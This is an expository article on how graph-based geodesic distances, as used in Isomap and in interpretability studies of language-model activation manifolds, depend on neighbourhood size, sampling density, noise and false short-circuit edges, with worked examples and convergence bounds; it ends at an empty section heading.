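# How graph-based geodesic distances depend on neighbourhood size and false edges

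## What is a graph distance, and why is it used to study neural networks?

A graph distance is an estimate of how far apart two data points are, measured along the curve or surface on which the data lie. To compute it, researchers link each point to a few near neighbours, assign each link a length, and find the shortest path between the two points through the resulting graph. The method became widely known in 2000 through Isomap, an algorithm for displaying high-dimensional data in a few dimensions. Neuroscientists have since proposed it for comparing brain activity with computer models. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained neural networks compute internally, use it on language models. The quality of the estimate depends heavily on which points the graph links.

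### Activations, curves and loops

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, that space has 4,096 dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses 99 sentences of the form "They are 30 years old", one for each age, which give 99 points at the model's nineteenth layer. The paper describes their arrangement as a line. At the same layer, days of the week form a circle and years form a helix.

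Shapes of this kind are called manifolds. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat at small scales, although it may bend through a larger space. Lines and loops are one-dimensional manifolds, no matter how many dimensions the surrounding space has.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a simple argument for expecting curves and loops in a language model's activations. They hypothesise that the values of a concept and the directions of the matching activations correspond one to one and continuously. If so, a concept whose values fill an interval, such as the years of a century, must appear as a curve, and a cyclic concept, such as the days of the year, must appear as a loop. They explain more tentatively why the curve bends. Much of what one layer passes to the next goes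 through linear operations. A plain arc is enough if later layers use only the value itself, but if they also use its square, its cube and so on, the curve has to wind through extra dimensions to make these available.

The distance between two points on a bent curve can be measured in two ways. The straight-line, or Euclidean, distance is measured through the surrounding space. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold, which here is the curve itself. For example, a flat spiral whose radius grows by one unit with each turn crosses the same ray at radius 1 and again at radius 2. The straight-line distance between these two points is 1, but the geodesic distance is about 9.5. If the spiral were a timeline, the straight-line distance would make two distant dates look close together.

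Modell and colleagues also give a reason to think that geodesic distance is the one that reflects meaning. Suppose that, for nearby values of a concept, the cosine similarity of their activations (the cosine of the angle between them) depends only on the squared distance d² between the values, through a smooth function g that decreases at zero. For activations scaled to length one, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2g(d²), which for small d is close to −2g′(0)d². A short step of length d in the concept therefore becomes a step of length about √(−2g′(0)) · d among the activations. Adding up these steps gives the theorem that path lengths on the manifold equal path lengths in the concept, up to a constant factor. The assumption covers only nearby values, so it doesn't determine what straight-line distance means for distant pairs.

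Knowing a manifold's shape is also useful for changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats weekdays as a cyclic concept with its own distance and argues that such edits should move activations along the manifold.

### From points to distances

The researcher does not know the manifold and has only a finite set of points, which may be single activations or averages. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which re-examines the weekday loop, averages activations over many prompts for each day. This gives seven points, few enough to fit a smooth closed curve through them directly. With hundreds of points in no obvious order, researchers more often use a graph.

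The next choice is the metric, the rule for measuring distance between two points. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses both Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity and so ignores the length of the vectors. For vectors of length one, both metrics rank neighbours identically, but cosine distance is a poor edge length because its sum along a curve shrinks towards zero as points are added, which does not happen with Euclidean distance. The sum shrinks because the cosine distance across a small angle θ is about θ²/2, so cutting one step into ten equal steps divides the total by roughly ten.

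Given a metric, one can build a neighbourhood graph, whose nodes are the data points and whose edges join points that count as near each other. A radius graph joins every pair of points closer than a fixed distance ε. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) graph joins each point to its k closest points. Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, note that practitioners mostly use k-NN graphs, although radius graphs are easier to analyse because each edge depends only on the two points it joins. An edge in a k-NN graph also depends on the positions of all the other points.

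Being a nearest neighbour is not a symmetric relation, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. An isolated point has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour may have many closer points of its own. A k-NN graph therefore needs a rule for when to connect two points. The union rule connects them if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, while the mutual rule requires both to be. The mutual graph never has more edges than the union graph, and it breaks into pieces more easily. The word "symmetric" can refer to either rule, so readers need to check which one a paper means. Maier and colleagues use it for the union rule, while *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering* (2025) uses it for the mutual rule.

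Each edge then receives a weight equal to the distance between its endpoints. The graph distance between two nodes is the smallest total weight of any path between them. The idea is that straight-line distance approximates geodesic distance well for close neighbours, so a long distance along the manifold is approximately the sum of short straight-line distances.

Dijkstra's algorithm is a standard way to find the shortest paths in a graph. It gives the starting node a distance of zero and every other node a provisional distance of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the unfinished node with the smallest provisional distance, marks that distance as final, and lowers the provisional distance of any neighbour that has a shorter route through this node. Running the algorithm from every node gives the distances between all pairs.

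Some distances stay infinite if the graph has more than one connected component. A connected component is a set of nodes linked by paths to one another but to no node outside the set. Because no path joins nodes in different components, the distance between them is infinite by convention, a convention that Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) follow in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*.

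Isomap adds one more stage, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) describe in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. It applies classical multidimensional scaling to the table of graph distances, giving each point coordinates in a few dimensions so that the geometry of the new layout matches the table as closely as possible. Their best-known demonstration is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which Isomap lays out flat using 1,000 points and k = 7. They also applied it to 698 pictures of a face, each with 64 by 64 pixels, so each picture is a point in 4,096 dimensions. With k = 6, Isomap produced three coordinates, which correlated with left-right pose (0.99), up-down pose (0.90) and lighting direction (0.92), respectively.

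Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020), in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, regard the shortest paths as the original idea in Isomap and the scaling as routine. A study that only compares distances with a known layout can leave out the scaling.

### An example with six points

Six points lie in order along a curve shaped like the letter C: A (3, 0), B (2, 0), C (0, 1), D (0, 3), E (2, 4) and F (3, 4). The ends of the curve, A and F, are 4 units apart in a straight line, while the route through all six points in order is 8.47 units long.

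The table gives the k-NN graph under the union rule for three values of k.

| k | Edges, with lengths | Graph distance from A to F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B 1.00, C–D 2.00, E–F 1.00 | infinite |
| 2 | the above, and B–C 2.24, D–E 2.24, A–C 3.16, D–F 3.16 | 8.32 |
| 3 | the above, and B–D 3.61, C–E 3.61, A–F 4.00 | 4.00 |

At k = 2, Dijkstra's algorithm starts at A and gives its neighbours B and C provisional distances of 1.00 and 3.16. B's distance becomes final first. The path to C through B is 3.24 long, so C keeps 3.16. From C the algorithm reaches D at 5.16, and from D it reaches E at 7.40 and F at 8.32. The path to F through E is 8.40 long, so F keeps 8.32, and the shortest path from A to F is A–C–D–F. It is slightly shorter than the route through all six points because the edges A–C and D–F cut the corners at B and E.

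The mutual rule would remove those two edges. C is one of the two points nearest to A, but the two points nearest to C are D and B. At k = 2, only the chain from A to F would remain, with a length of 8.47.

Raising k from 2 to 3 halves the distance from A to F, because A's third-nearest point, after B and C, is F, on the other side of the opening. The mutual rule still allows an edge between them, since A is also F's third-nearest point.

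### Comparing the distances with a known layout

We need a reference structure, meaning the known order or distances, to judge whether a model's activations follow a timeline or a colour wheel. The reference distance between two years is the number of years separating them. For two days of the year, it is the number of days between them going the shorter way round the calendar, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart.

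One common comparison is the Pearson correlation between graph distance and reference distance over all pairs of points, which measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. It reaches 1 when graph distances are exactly proportional to reference distances, but also when the two differ by an added constant, so it helps to look at the scatter plot as well. Another comparison uses only the order of the points. It is the rank correlation between the known sequence and each point's graph distance from a chosen starting point, such as the earliest year. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, while Kendall's depends on how many pairs are in the right order and how many are in the wrong one.

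If the reference for the six points is their place in the sequence, from 1 to 6, then at k = 2 the positions measured from A are in perfect order and Spearman's coefficient is 1. The Pearson correlation over the 15 pairs is 0.97 rather than 1 because the points are unevenly spaced. At k = 3 the order from A becomes A, B, C, F, D, E, and Spearman's coefficient falls to 0.83 and the Pearson correlation to 0.81. Both are still fairly high, even though the two ends of the letter are now neighbours in the graph.

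The two comparisons can also disagree when the graph is correct. Stretching one part of a curve and compressing another keeps the points in order, so the rank correlation stays the same but the Pearson correlation drops. Modell and colleagues found that twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, were in almost perfect order, but their spacing fitted a logarithmic scale better than the calendar. Rank correlation from a starting point is also unsuited to loops, because the distance from 1 January along a yearly cycle grows until early July and then shrinks. The comparison over pairs is the natural choice for loops.

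Neither coefficient shows how the manifold bends in the surrounding space. Trosset and Büyükbaş place 200 equally spaced points on a long thin rectangle and 200 on a circle of the same perimeter, and the distances along the two curves are identical. A good match with the colour wheel is therefore evidence that the hues form a closed loop in the right order with about the right spacing, but not that the loop is round.

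### Too few edges and too many

The example shows both ways a neighbourhood graph can fail. When k or ε is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces. At k = 1 the six points form three separate pairs, so most distances are infinite. In larger data sets, only a few outliers may be disconnected, and Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest deleting them. But if the graph splits into several large pieces, it contains no information about how far apart they are.

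When k or ε is too large, the graph acquires short-circuit edges, such as A–F, which join points that are close in the surrounding space but far apart along the manifold. Cukierski and Foran (2008) call these edges shortcuts in *Using Betweenness Centrality to Identify Manifold Shortcuts*. On the spiral described earlier, an edge between neighbouring turns replaces a path of 9.5 units with one of 1 unit, and it also shortens the paths between many other pairs of points on either side. Noise can produce the same result at a modest k by pushing a point into the gap between two turns.

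This sensitivity is sometimes useful. Lin and Kriegeskorte compare a figure of eight whose strands cross with one whose strands narrowly miss, and graph distances separate the two cases far more clearly than straight-line distances do. But the method cannot distinguish a real crossing from an accidental "short-circuit" edge. Such an edge is harder to notice than a disconnected graph, which has some infinite distances, because it leaves all distances finite and nothing in the table marks the wrong ones.

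## Under what conditions does the graph distance match the true distance?

The true distance here is the geodesic distance, even if it differs from the distance on a calendar or a colour wheel. In 2000, the year Isomap was published, Bernstein, de Silva, Langford and Tenenbaum proved the main guarantee for graph distances. They showed that graph distances approach geodesic distances, for all pairs of points at once, if the edges are short compared with the bends of the manifold and the data points are closely spaced compared with the length of the edges.

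### The theorem

The theorem is simplest for a radius graph, which joins every pair of points closer than ε. It involves two quantities that describe the manifold and one that describes the sample:

- The minimum radius of curvature, r0, is the radius of the tightest bend in any shortest path on the manifold. For a circle it is the circle's own radius, and for a gently curved sheet it is large.
- The minimum branch separation, s0, is the largest number such that any two points less than s0 apart in a straight line are at most π·r0 apart along the manifold. For a rolled-up sheet, it is roughly the gap between neighbouring turns.
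- The sampling gap, δ, is the largest distance, measured along the manifold, from any point of the manifold to the nearest data point. For evenly spaced points on a curve, δ is half the spacing.

Let λ1 and λ2 be the largest acceptable errors, as fractions, below and above the true distance. Suppose that

ε < s0, ε ≤ (2/π)·r0·√(24λ1), and δ ≤ λ2·ε/4.

Then every pair of data points at geodesic distance d satisfies

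(1 − λ1)·d ≤ graph distance ≤ (1 + λ2)·d.

Tenenbaum and colleagues give this bound in a note to the Isomap article, with a minimum density of points in place of the condition on δ. Trosset and Büyükbaş prove the version with δ, using a single λ for both errors. They also explain that the original proof's assumption of a "geodesically convex" manifold excludes no compact connected manifold, because all of them have the property that Bernstein and colleagues defined under that name. The assumption had reinforced the mistaken impression that Isomap fails on surfaces with holes or irregular outlines.

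If graph distances can be up to 5% too long or too short, they rank two true distances correctly whenever the longer one exceeds the shorter by more than about 10.5%, because 1.05/0.95 ≈ 1.105. Distances that differ by less may be ranked in the wrong order.

### What each condition prevents

The condition on the sampling gap keeps graph distances from being too long. Trosset and Büyükbaş show this by cutting the true shortest path into pieces of length ε − 2δ and replacing each cut point with a data point at most δ away. Consecutive data points are then at most δ + (ε − 2δ) + δ = ε apart, so the graph has an edge between them. Each edge is at most ε long and covers ε − 2δ of the true path, so the graph path is at most ε/(ε − 2δ) times as long as the true one. For δ = λ2·ε/4 this factor is 1/(1 − λ2/2), which is less than 1 + λ2. With sparser data the path would zigzag more, or the graph might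 have no path at all.

The curvature condition keeps graph distances from being too short. Each edge is a straight chord, so it is shorter than the arc it replaces. On a circle of radius r0, an arc of length ℓ has a chord of length 2r0·sin(ℓ/2r0). Bernstein and colleagues proved that a curve of the same length that bends no more sharply than this circle has a chord at least as long, provided ℓ ≤ π·r0. Since sin u ≥ u − u³/6, the chord is at least (1 − ℓ²/24r0²)·ℓ, so it is shorter than the arc by at most a fraction λ1 if ℓ ≤ r0·√(24λ1). The condition includes the factor 2/π because ε limits the length of the chord, and an arc in this range can be up to π/2 times as long as its chord.

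The chord formula applies only to arcs no longer than π·r0, and the condition ε < s0 ensures that every edge spans such an arc. Without this condition, the graph could contain short-circuit edges, and the formula would not limit how much distance they remove. Slightly exceeding the curvature limit makes the error only slightly larger than planned, but if ε is even slightly above the branch separation s0, a single edge can remove a whole turn of a spiral from the path.

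The neighbourhood size ε must be small enough for the manifold's curvature and branch separation, but many times larger than the sampling gap δ, so only dense data can satisfy all the conditions.

### How many points does 5% accuracy take?

One turn of the spiral in the previous section is 9.5 units long and its tightest bend has a radius of about 1, so it is close to a curve of length 10·r0. To keep the graph distance within 5% of the true distance on such a curve, the curvature condition gives ε ≤ (2/π)·√1.2·r0, or about 0.70·r0. The sampling condition then gives δ ≤ 0.05 × 0.70·r0/4, or about 0.0087·r0. Evenly spaced points can be 2δ apart, so the curve needs roughly 570 of them. A typical set of concepts, such as 12 months or 100 years, has far fewer.

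The table extends this calculation to other errors, randomly placed points and a surface, assuming throughout that ε is also below s0. The figures for random points use the density condition of Tenenbaum and colleagues and give a 95% probability that the bound holds for every pair.

| Error allowed | Largest ε | Evenly spaced points, curve of length 10·r0 | Random points, same curve | Square grid, sheet with sides of 10·r0 |
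|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99·r0 | 200 | 3,900 | 82,000 |
| 5% | 0.70·r0 | 570 | 12,000 | 660,000 |
| 1% | 0.31·r0 | 6,400 | 170,000 | 82 million |

With 100 evenly spaced points on this curve, the error is guaranteed to be at most 16%, and with 12 points, at most 66%. The published condition for k-NN graphs is stricter and requires about 420,000 random points, with k close to 15,000, for a 5% error on the same curve.

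These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are far too strict for curves. If the graph links each point to the next one along a curve, the chain of chords between two points is never longer than the curve, so graph distances cannot be too long, whatever the sampling gap. It is enough to keep ε below both 0.70·r0 and s0 while still linking consecutive points, which takes only 16 evenly spaced points on a noiseless curve of length 10·r0. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle, each linked to the next, give distances only 1.1% too short. The sampling condition matters more on surfaces, where a path has to leave the direct line to reach the next data point, but it is stricter than necessary there too. Isomap flattened the Swiss roll with 1,000 points, far fewer than one would expect from the table for a sheet of moderate size.

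A small set of concepts can therefore give accurate distances, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Trosset and Büyükbaş write that sampling as densely as the proof requires is "rarely possible in practice".

Researchers also do not know r0 or s0 for a new data set. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, objected that choosing the right neighbourhood size requires information about the manifold that the algorithm is meant to discover. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford correctly answered in a published reply that r0 and s0 bound the worst case and that the algorithm runs without them. But without these values, a researcher can use the theorem to understand why graph distances fail and usually cannot use it to certify a particular set of distances.

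### Later bounds

*Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation* (Arias-Castro and Le Gouic, 2017) treats the two halves of the theorem separately. In the notation used here, it shows that the graph distance is at most (1 + 4δ/ε)·d whenever δ ≤ ε/4. This upper bound doesn't require smoothness, so it also applies to shapes with corners. The lower bound requires a limit on how sharply shortest paths bend. If ε is at most r0/3 and small enough to avoid jumps between branches, the true distance is at most 1 + 0.2·(ε/r0)² times the graph distance. At ε = r0/3, the true distance is therefore at most about 2% longer than the graph distance.

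They also prove that, as ε and δ/ε shrink, every shortest path in the graph comes close, along its whole length, to some shortest path on the manifold. This matters to anyone who wants to know which points lie between two others as well as how far apart the two are.

In principle, ε should be chosen to balance the error from cutting corners, which grows like ε², against the error from zigzagging, which grows like δ/ε. As Arias-Castro and Chau (2020) point out in *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning*, the two balance when ε is proportional to the cube root of δ, which gives a relative error of order δ^(2/3). Reducing the error tenfold then requires δ to be about 32 times smaller, which on a sheet means 1,000 times as many points. The rate improves to order δ if the surface can be unrolled into a convex flat shape, as the Swiss roll can.

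Arias-Castro and Chau then show that one can estimate distances more accurately than with a neighbourhood graph by first rebuilding the surface as a mesh of small flat pieces and measuring distances on the mesh. The error falls to order δ², and no method can achieve a better rate in general. A tenfold reduction in error on a sheet then requires only ten times as many points. The mesh in their proof takes too much computation to build, and the more practical construction they discuss requires the direction of the surface at each data point, which researchers would have to estimate.

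On a curve, the corresponding mesh is the chain of points in order. Its relative error is about δ²/6r0² for evenly spaced points, which explains why 12 months can give such accurate distances. A neighbourhood graph gets close to this chain when ε is just large enough to link consecutive points.

*Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) simplifies the conditions by limiting ε with a single quantity, the reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a unique nearest point on the manifold. It is never larger than r0, and for two parallel strands it is at most half the gap between them, so an ε below the reach avoids both sharp bends and neighbouring branches. The paper also shows how error in the graph distances affects the coordinates that Isomap produces.

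### Uneven density

Data points rarely cover a manifold evenly. A radius graph connects only points within a fixed distance of each other, so sparse regions lose their connections first as the radius shrinks. A k-NN graph connects each point to its k nearest neighbours however far away they are, so its edges are longer in sparse regions. Among n points on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to (k/(np))^(1/d), where p is the local density. At a tenth of the density, edges are therefore ten times as long on a curve and about three times as long on a surface.

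A k-NN graph tends to keep sparse regions connected, at the risk of short-circuit edges there. The sparsest region limits how large k can safely be, even if a larger k would suit the rest of the data. Dense clusters can become disconnected instead. In a tight group of more than k points, every point's k nearest neighbours lie inside the group. Such a group connects to the rest of the graph only if some outside points have group members among their own k nearest neighbours and the graph uses the union rule.

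Tenenbaum and colleagues consider k easier to set than ε because k does not depend on the scale of the data, but they warn that using k can give misleading results when the number of dimensions varies between regions. They also state that graph distances still converge to geodesic distances when density is uneven, although the number of points needed may be impractically large.

That result depends on giving each edge its length as its weight. Some software instead counts edges, treating every hop as equal. Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, worked out what this hop count converges to in a k-NN graph. As n grows, with k growing somewhat faster than log n but remaining a vanishing fraction of n, the suitably rescaled hop count approaches the smallest possible value of

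∫ p(x)^(1/d) ds

over all paths between the two points, where ds is a small step along the path. Each step therefore counts for more where the data are dense. The reason is that hops are long in sparse regions, so crossing them takes few hops. Shortest paths consequently make large detours around dense regions, and Alamgir and von Luxburg show that Isomap produces a badly distorted layout from such a graph.

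A path along a curve cannot take a detour, but the bias remains. With d = 1, the integral is the share of the data lying between the two points, so hop counts measure rank rather than length. Suppose a model's activations for the years of a century are far apart at one end of the curve and crowded at the other. With one data point per year, hop counts would still make the years look evenly spaced. Measuring how the model spaces the years requires edge lengths.

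Cosine distance has the opposite bias to hop counts. It behaves like a squared length over short steps, so its shortest paths tend to pass through dense regions, where the hops are short.

### Noise

The theorem applies to data points that lie exactly on the manifold. Activations don't lie exactly on it, because the activation for a given year also varies with the wording of the prompt. Balasubramanian and Schwartz produced short-circuit edges by adding noise to the Swiss roll. In their reply, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford adjust the theorem for noise that moves each point by at most c. The largest safe ε falls by 2c, because two points on neighbouring branches can each move c towards the other. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so one chooses a c that the noise is unlikely to exceed at any data point. More points make a rare large displacement more likely, but they also allow a smaller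 ε. In their simulations the second effect was stronger, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 points raised the tolerable noise from about 12% to 20% of the branch separation.

Noise also lowers the curvature limit. *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024) models noisy data as points in a tube of radius τ around the manifold. The tube's minimum radius of curvature is r0 − τ, because a path through it can follow the inside of a bend. If τ is 0.3·r0, the largest ε for a 5% error drops from 0.70·r0 to 0.49·r0. But the theorem would also require data points throughout the tube, which has as many dimensions as the surrounding space, and no realistic sample could fill a tube in 4,096 dimensions.

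In so many dimensions, noise also tends to increase the distances between points, which is hard to picture from a Swiss roll. If every point receives independent noise with variance σ² in each of its D coordinates, the squared distance between two points grows by 2σ²D on average, whatever the original distance. This happens because random displacements in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other and to the line between the points, so they nearly always push the points apart.

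Noise that adds a constant to every squared distance lengthens short edges proportionally far more than long ones. Suppose points lie one unit apart on a straight line and the noise adds 3 to every squared distance. A one-unit edge then measures √(1 + 3) = 2, so five of them measure 10, while a single five-unit edge measures √(25 + 3), or about 5.3. Without noise the two routes would be equally long, but with it the shortest path uses the longest edges available. Raising k therefore shortens graph distances even when it adds no short-circuit edges, and a researcher who sees distances fall as k grows cannot tell from this alone whether short-circuit edges are the cause.

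The same inflation makes real short-circuit edges more harmful. With noise, an edge across a gap of 3 units measures about 3.5, while ten hops of one unit each measure 20 in total. Replacing those hops with the edge shortens the route by a factor of nearly six, compared with 3.3 without noise.

Noise affects the choice of neighbours less than the edge lengths, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves their order unchanged. With independent noise in 4,096 coordinates, the added amount varies by about 2% from pair to pair. In the example, the added amount would have to be about a hundred times larger before this variation made it hard to tell neighbours one unit apart from points three units apart. Noise in activations is probably less evenly spread. If it lay in only 50 directions, the added amount would vary by about 20%, and much less noise would make near and far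 points hard to tell apart.

More data points do not remove the inflation. In the noiseless theory, accuracy improves without limit as the sample grows and ε shrinks. But when noise adds 3 to every squared distance, hardly any two points are closer than √3 (about 1.7), so a radius graph with a smaller ε has almost no edges. Averaging 30 activations for the same concept is more effective. It divides the noise variance by 30 if the noise is independent across prompts, so the added 3 becomes 0.1. Five hops of true length 1 then total 5.24, and the single edge of true length 5 measures 5.01. Averaging cannot remove a shift that all the prompts share.

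### Recovering distances from noisy measurements

Recent theory shows that true distances can still be estimated from noisy measurements if there are enough independent ones. In *Recovering Geodesic Distances from Noisy Observations*, Fefferman, Marty and Ren (2025) assume one noisy measurement for each pair of randomly sampled points. The average measurement for a pair must be an increasing function of the true distance, but the function can be unknown. The errors must be independent and rarely extreme, but their distribution can differ from pair to pair.

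The method first finds a cluster of close neighbours around each point. To estimate the distance between two points, it averages the measurements between every point in one cluster and every point in the other, so that the independent errors largely cancel. A procedure called ruler-building then works out the unknown function, which the method uses to convert the averages into distances. On a d-dimensional manifold of diameter 1, the method recovers every distance to within roughly η, apart from logarithmic factors, using a number of points proportional to η^(−2d−2). Halving the error takes 16 times as many points on a curve and 64 times as many on a surface.

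The theorem proves what is possible but does not provide a practical method. It covers only values of η below about one millionth, for which η^(−4), the figure for a curve, exceeds 10^24. Fefferman and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would probably require a weaker assumption than independent errors. Errors in the distances between activations are not independent, because noise that moves one point changes all of that point's distances together.

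Bent manifolds are a further obstacle, because straight-line distance does not always increase with geodesic distance, as on a spiral. Fefferman and colleagues extend their result to data in which many of the longer distances are missing, and recover these by adding up shorter ones, much as Dijkstra's algorithm does. But in their model, measurements are missing by chance, independently of the errors. A neighbourhood graph selects its edges by the noisy distances, so it is most likely to keep a false edge when noise has made two distant points look close.

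## How much damage can one false edge do?

A single short-circuit edge can change up to half of all the distances in a graph, because it shortens the route between many pairs of points besides the two it joins. How much the distances change depends on the edge's length and, above all, on where it attaches.

### The update rule

Suppose the distances d(i, j) between all pairs of nodes in a graph are known, and someone adds an edge of length w between nodes a and b. The new distance from i to j is the smallest of three numbers:

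d(i, j),  d(i, a) + w + d(b, j),  and  d(i, b) + w + d(a, j).

This follows because a shortest path never crosses the same edge twice, since cutting out the detour between the two crossings would make it shorter. The new shortest path therefore either avoids the added edge and has the old length, or crosses it once, from a to b or from b to a. The parts before and after the crossing use only old edges, so their lengths are old distances too. *Faster Incremental All-pairs Shortest Paths* (Slobbe, Bergamini and Meyerhenke, 2016) traces the rule to a 1985 algorithm by Even and Gazit. *p-ISOMAP* (Choo, Reddy and colleagues) builds on it to update an Isomap graph when k changes.

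In the example of six points on the letter C, the distance from A to F at k = 2 was 8.32. Adding the single edge A–F, with length 4.00, reduces that distance to 4.00. It also reduces the distance from A to E from 7.40 to 5.00, because the route through F has length 4.00 + 1.00. The distance from B to F also falls from 7.40 to 5.00, and the distance from B to E falls from 6.48 to 6.00. The distances between the other 11 pairs don't change. For instance, the route from A to D through F has length 7.16, which is longer than the existing route of 5.16.

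Adding an edge can't lengthen any distance, because all the old paths are still there. An edge of length w between a and b can't shorten any distance by more than d(a, b) − w, the amount it saves between a and b, because any path that crosses it could take the old route from a to b instead. On the spiral described earlier, an edge of 1 unit replaces a path of 9.5 units, so no distance can shrink by more than 8.5 units.

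The rule also shows which points an edge affects. A node i gets closer to some other node only if its distances to a and b differ by more than w. *Faster Betweenness Centrality Updates in Evolving Networks* (Bergamini, Meyerhenke and colleagues, 2017) describes the same test for graphs in which every edge has length 1. In these graphs, the new edge changes nothing for i if the two distances are equal, adds shortest paths from i without changing its distances if they differ by one, and brings some nodes closer to i if they differ by more. When a false edge on a curve is very short, the two distances differ by more than w for all points except those about halfway between a and b, so almost every row of the distance table contains errors.

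### Joining the ends of a line

When many points are spread evenly along a line of length 1, the true distance between positions x and y is t = |x − y|. If a false edge of negligible length joins the two ends, the update rule changes this distance to the smaller of t and 1 − t, which is the distance around a ring.

The edge shortens every distance greater than ½. For two random positions on the line, t has the probability density 2(1 − t), so the share of pairs with t > ½ is

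∫ 2(1 − t) dt from ½ to 1 = ¼.

With 1,000 points, one false edge therefore gives about 125,000 pairs the wrong distance. The distance between the two ends of the line changes most, falling from 1 to 0.

The Pearson correlation between the new distances and the true ones follows from a few averages. The true distance has mean 1/3 and variance 1/18. The distance around the ring is equally likely to take any value between 0 and ½, so it has mean 1/4 and variance 1/48. The covariance of the two is also 1/48. The correlation is therefore

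(1/48) / √(1/18 × 1/48) = √(3/8) ≈ 0.61.

It was 1 before the edge was added. Spearman's coefficient, measured from the first point on the line, falls further, from 1 to 0, because the edge turns the line into a loop.

### Joining two points near the middle

If the false edge instead joins positions 0.4 and 0.6, the graph becomes a loop of length 0.2 with two tails of length 0.4 attached at the same point.

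This edge shortens the distances between more pairs of points than the one that joined the ends. Pairs with one point on each tail make up 32% of the total, and their distances all shrink by exactly 0.2. Another 32% have one point on a tail and one on the loop. Half of these distances shrink, because the false edge is a shorter way to the far half of the loop. Pairs with both points on the loop make up 4%, and a quarter of their distances shrink. In total, the edge shortens 49% of distances, but the Pearson correlation with the true distances is still 0.947.

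The correlation stays high because the edge shortens the distance between every pair of points on opposite tails by the same 0.2. Most of these distances are long and remain long. Joining the ends instead turns the longest distances into the shortest. The average distance falls from 0.333 to about 0.25 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The table also includes two edges with intermediate positions. The last column gives Spearman's coefficient between true position and graph distance from the start of the line.

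| Positions joined | Share of pairs shortened | Average distance | Pearson correlation over all pairs | Spearman correlation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 25% | 0.250 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.125 and 0.875 | 36% | 0.204 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 44% | 0.198 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 49% | 0.253 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

An edge that attaches an eighth of the way in from each end lowers the Pearson correlation more than one that joins the ends, because it shortens more pairs and still removes up to 0.75 from a distance. But the share of shortened pairs is a poor guide to the damage, since it is largest for the edge that lowers both coefficients least.

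The number of false edges also predicts the damage poorly. Suppose ten very short false edges, evenly spaced along the line, each skip a stretch of 0.05. Together they bypass half the line, but they shorten all long distances in about the same proportion, so the Pearson correlation stays at about 0.99. A single false edge between the ends lowers the correlation far more.

False edges often lie side by side, because two parts of a manifold that come close to each other usually do so at many points. Gashler and Martinez (2012), in *Robust Manifold Learning With CycleCut*, linked each of 1,000 points on a folded sheet to its 14 nearest neighbours and found 63 false edges, less than 1% of the total. If a graph already has one very short false edge, adding a second whose ends lie within a distance h of the first one's ends can shorten any path by at most another 2h. The first edge in such a bundle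 therefore causes most of the shortening, and deleting all but one would correct little of the error.

One false edge can misplace points even when the correlation is 0.95, which would normally count as strong evidence that a model's activations follow a known order. If the line were a timeline from 1900 to 2000, the false edge between 0.4 and 0.6 would put 1940 and 1960 in the same place, with 1950 on a side loop ten years away from both. Uneven spacing alone can lower the correlation by a similar amount, as it did for the six points at k = 2, to 0.97. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the coefficient alone whether a false edge or uneven spacing lowered it.

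### How false edges get into a graph

Choo and colleagues note that raising the neighbourhood size k by one adds roughly as many edges as there are data points, and any of these could be a short circuit. In their pictures of the Swiss roll, Isomap lays the sheet out flat at k = 8, but at k = 100 the layout shows the curled shape of the original roll because the graph distances have come close to straight-line distances.

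A common kind of false edge is the long edge that keeps a sparse region of a k-NN graph connected. *From Global to Local Correlation* (2025) describes a point on the boundary of a curved region, where the point's k-th nearest neighbour lies on the far side of a valley.

False edges can arise even without noise if two distant parts of a manifold look alike. Gashler and Martinez give the example of a robot that photographs a park with two similar benches. The photographs of the two benches are close together in image space, although the robot has to cross the park to get from one bench to the other. They found the same problem with 4,680 small windows cut from a picture of rocky terrain, because an area on one side of the picture resembled an area on the other. Isomap with 12 neighbours often assigned similar positions to very different windows.

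A few badly displaced points can have the same effect as a false edge. *From which world is your graph?* (2017) illustrates this with noisy estimates of points along a curve. The shortest path between two well-placed points passes through several misplaced ones, so its length is very different from the distance along the curve.

### The 2002 exchange in *Science*

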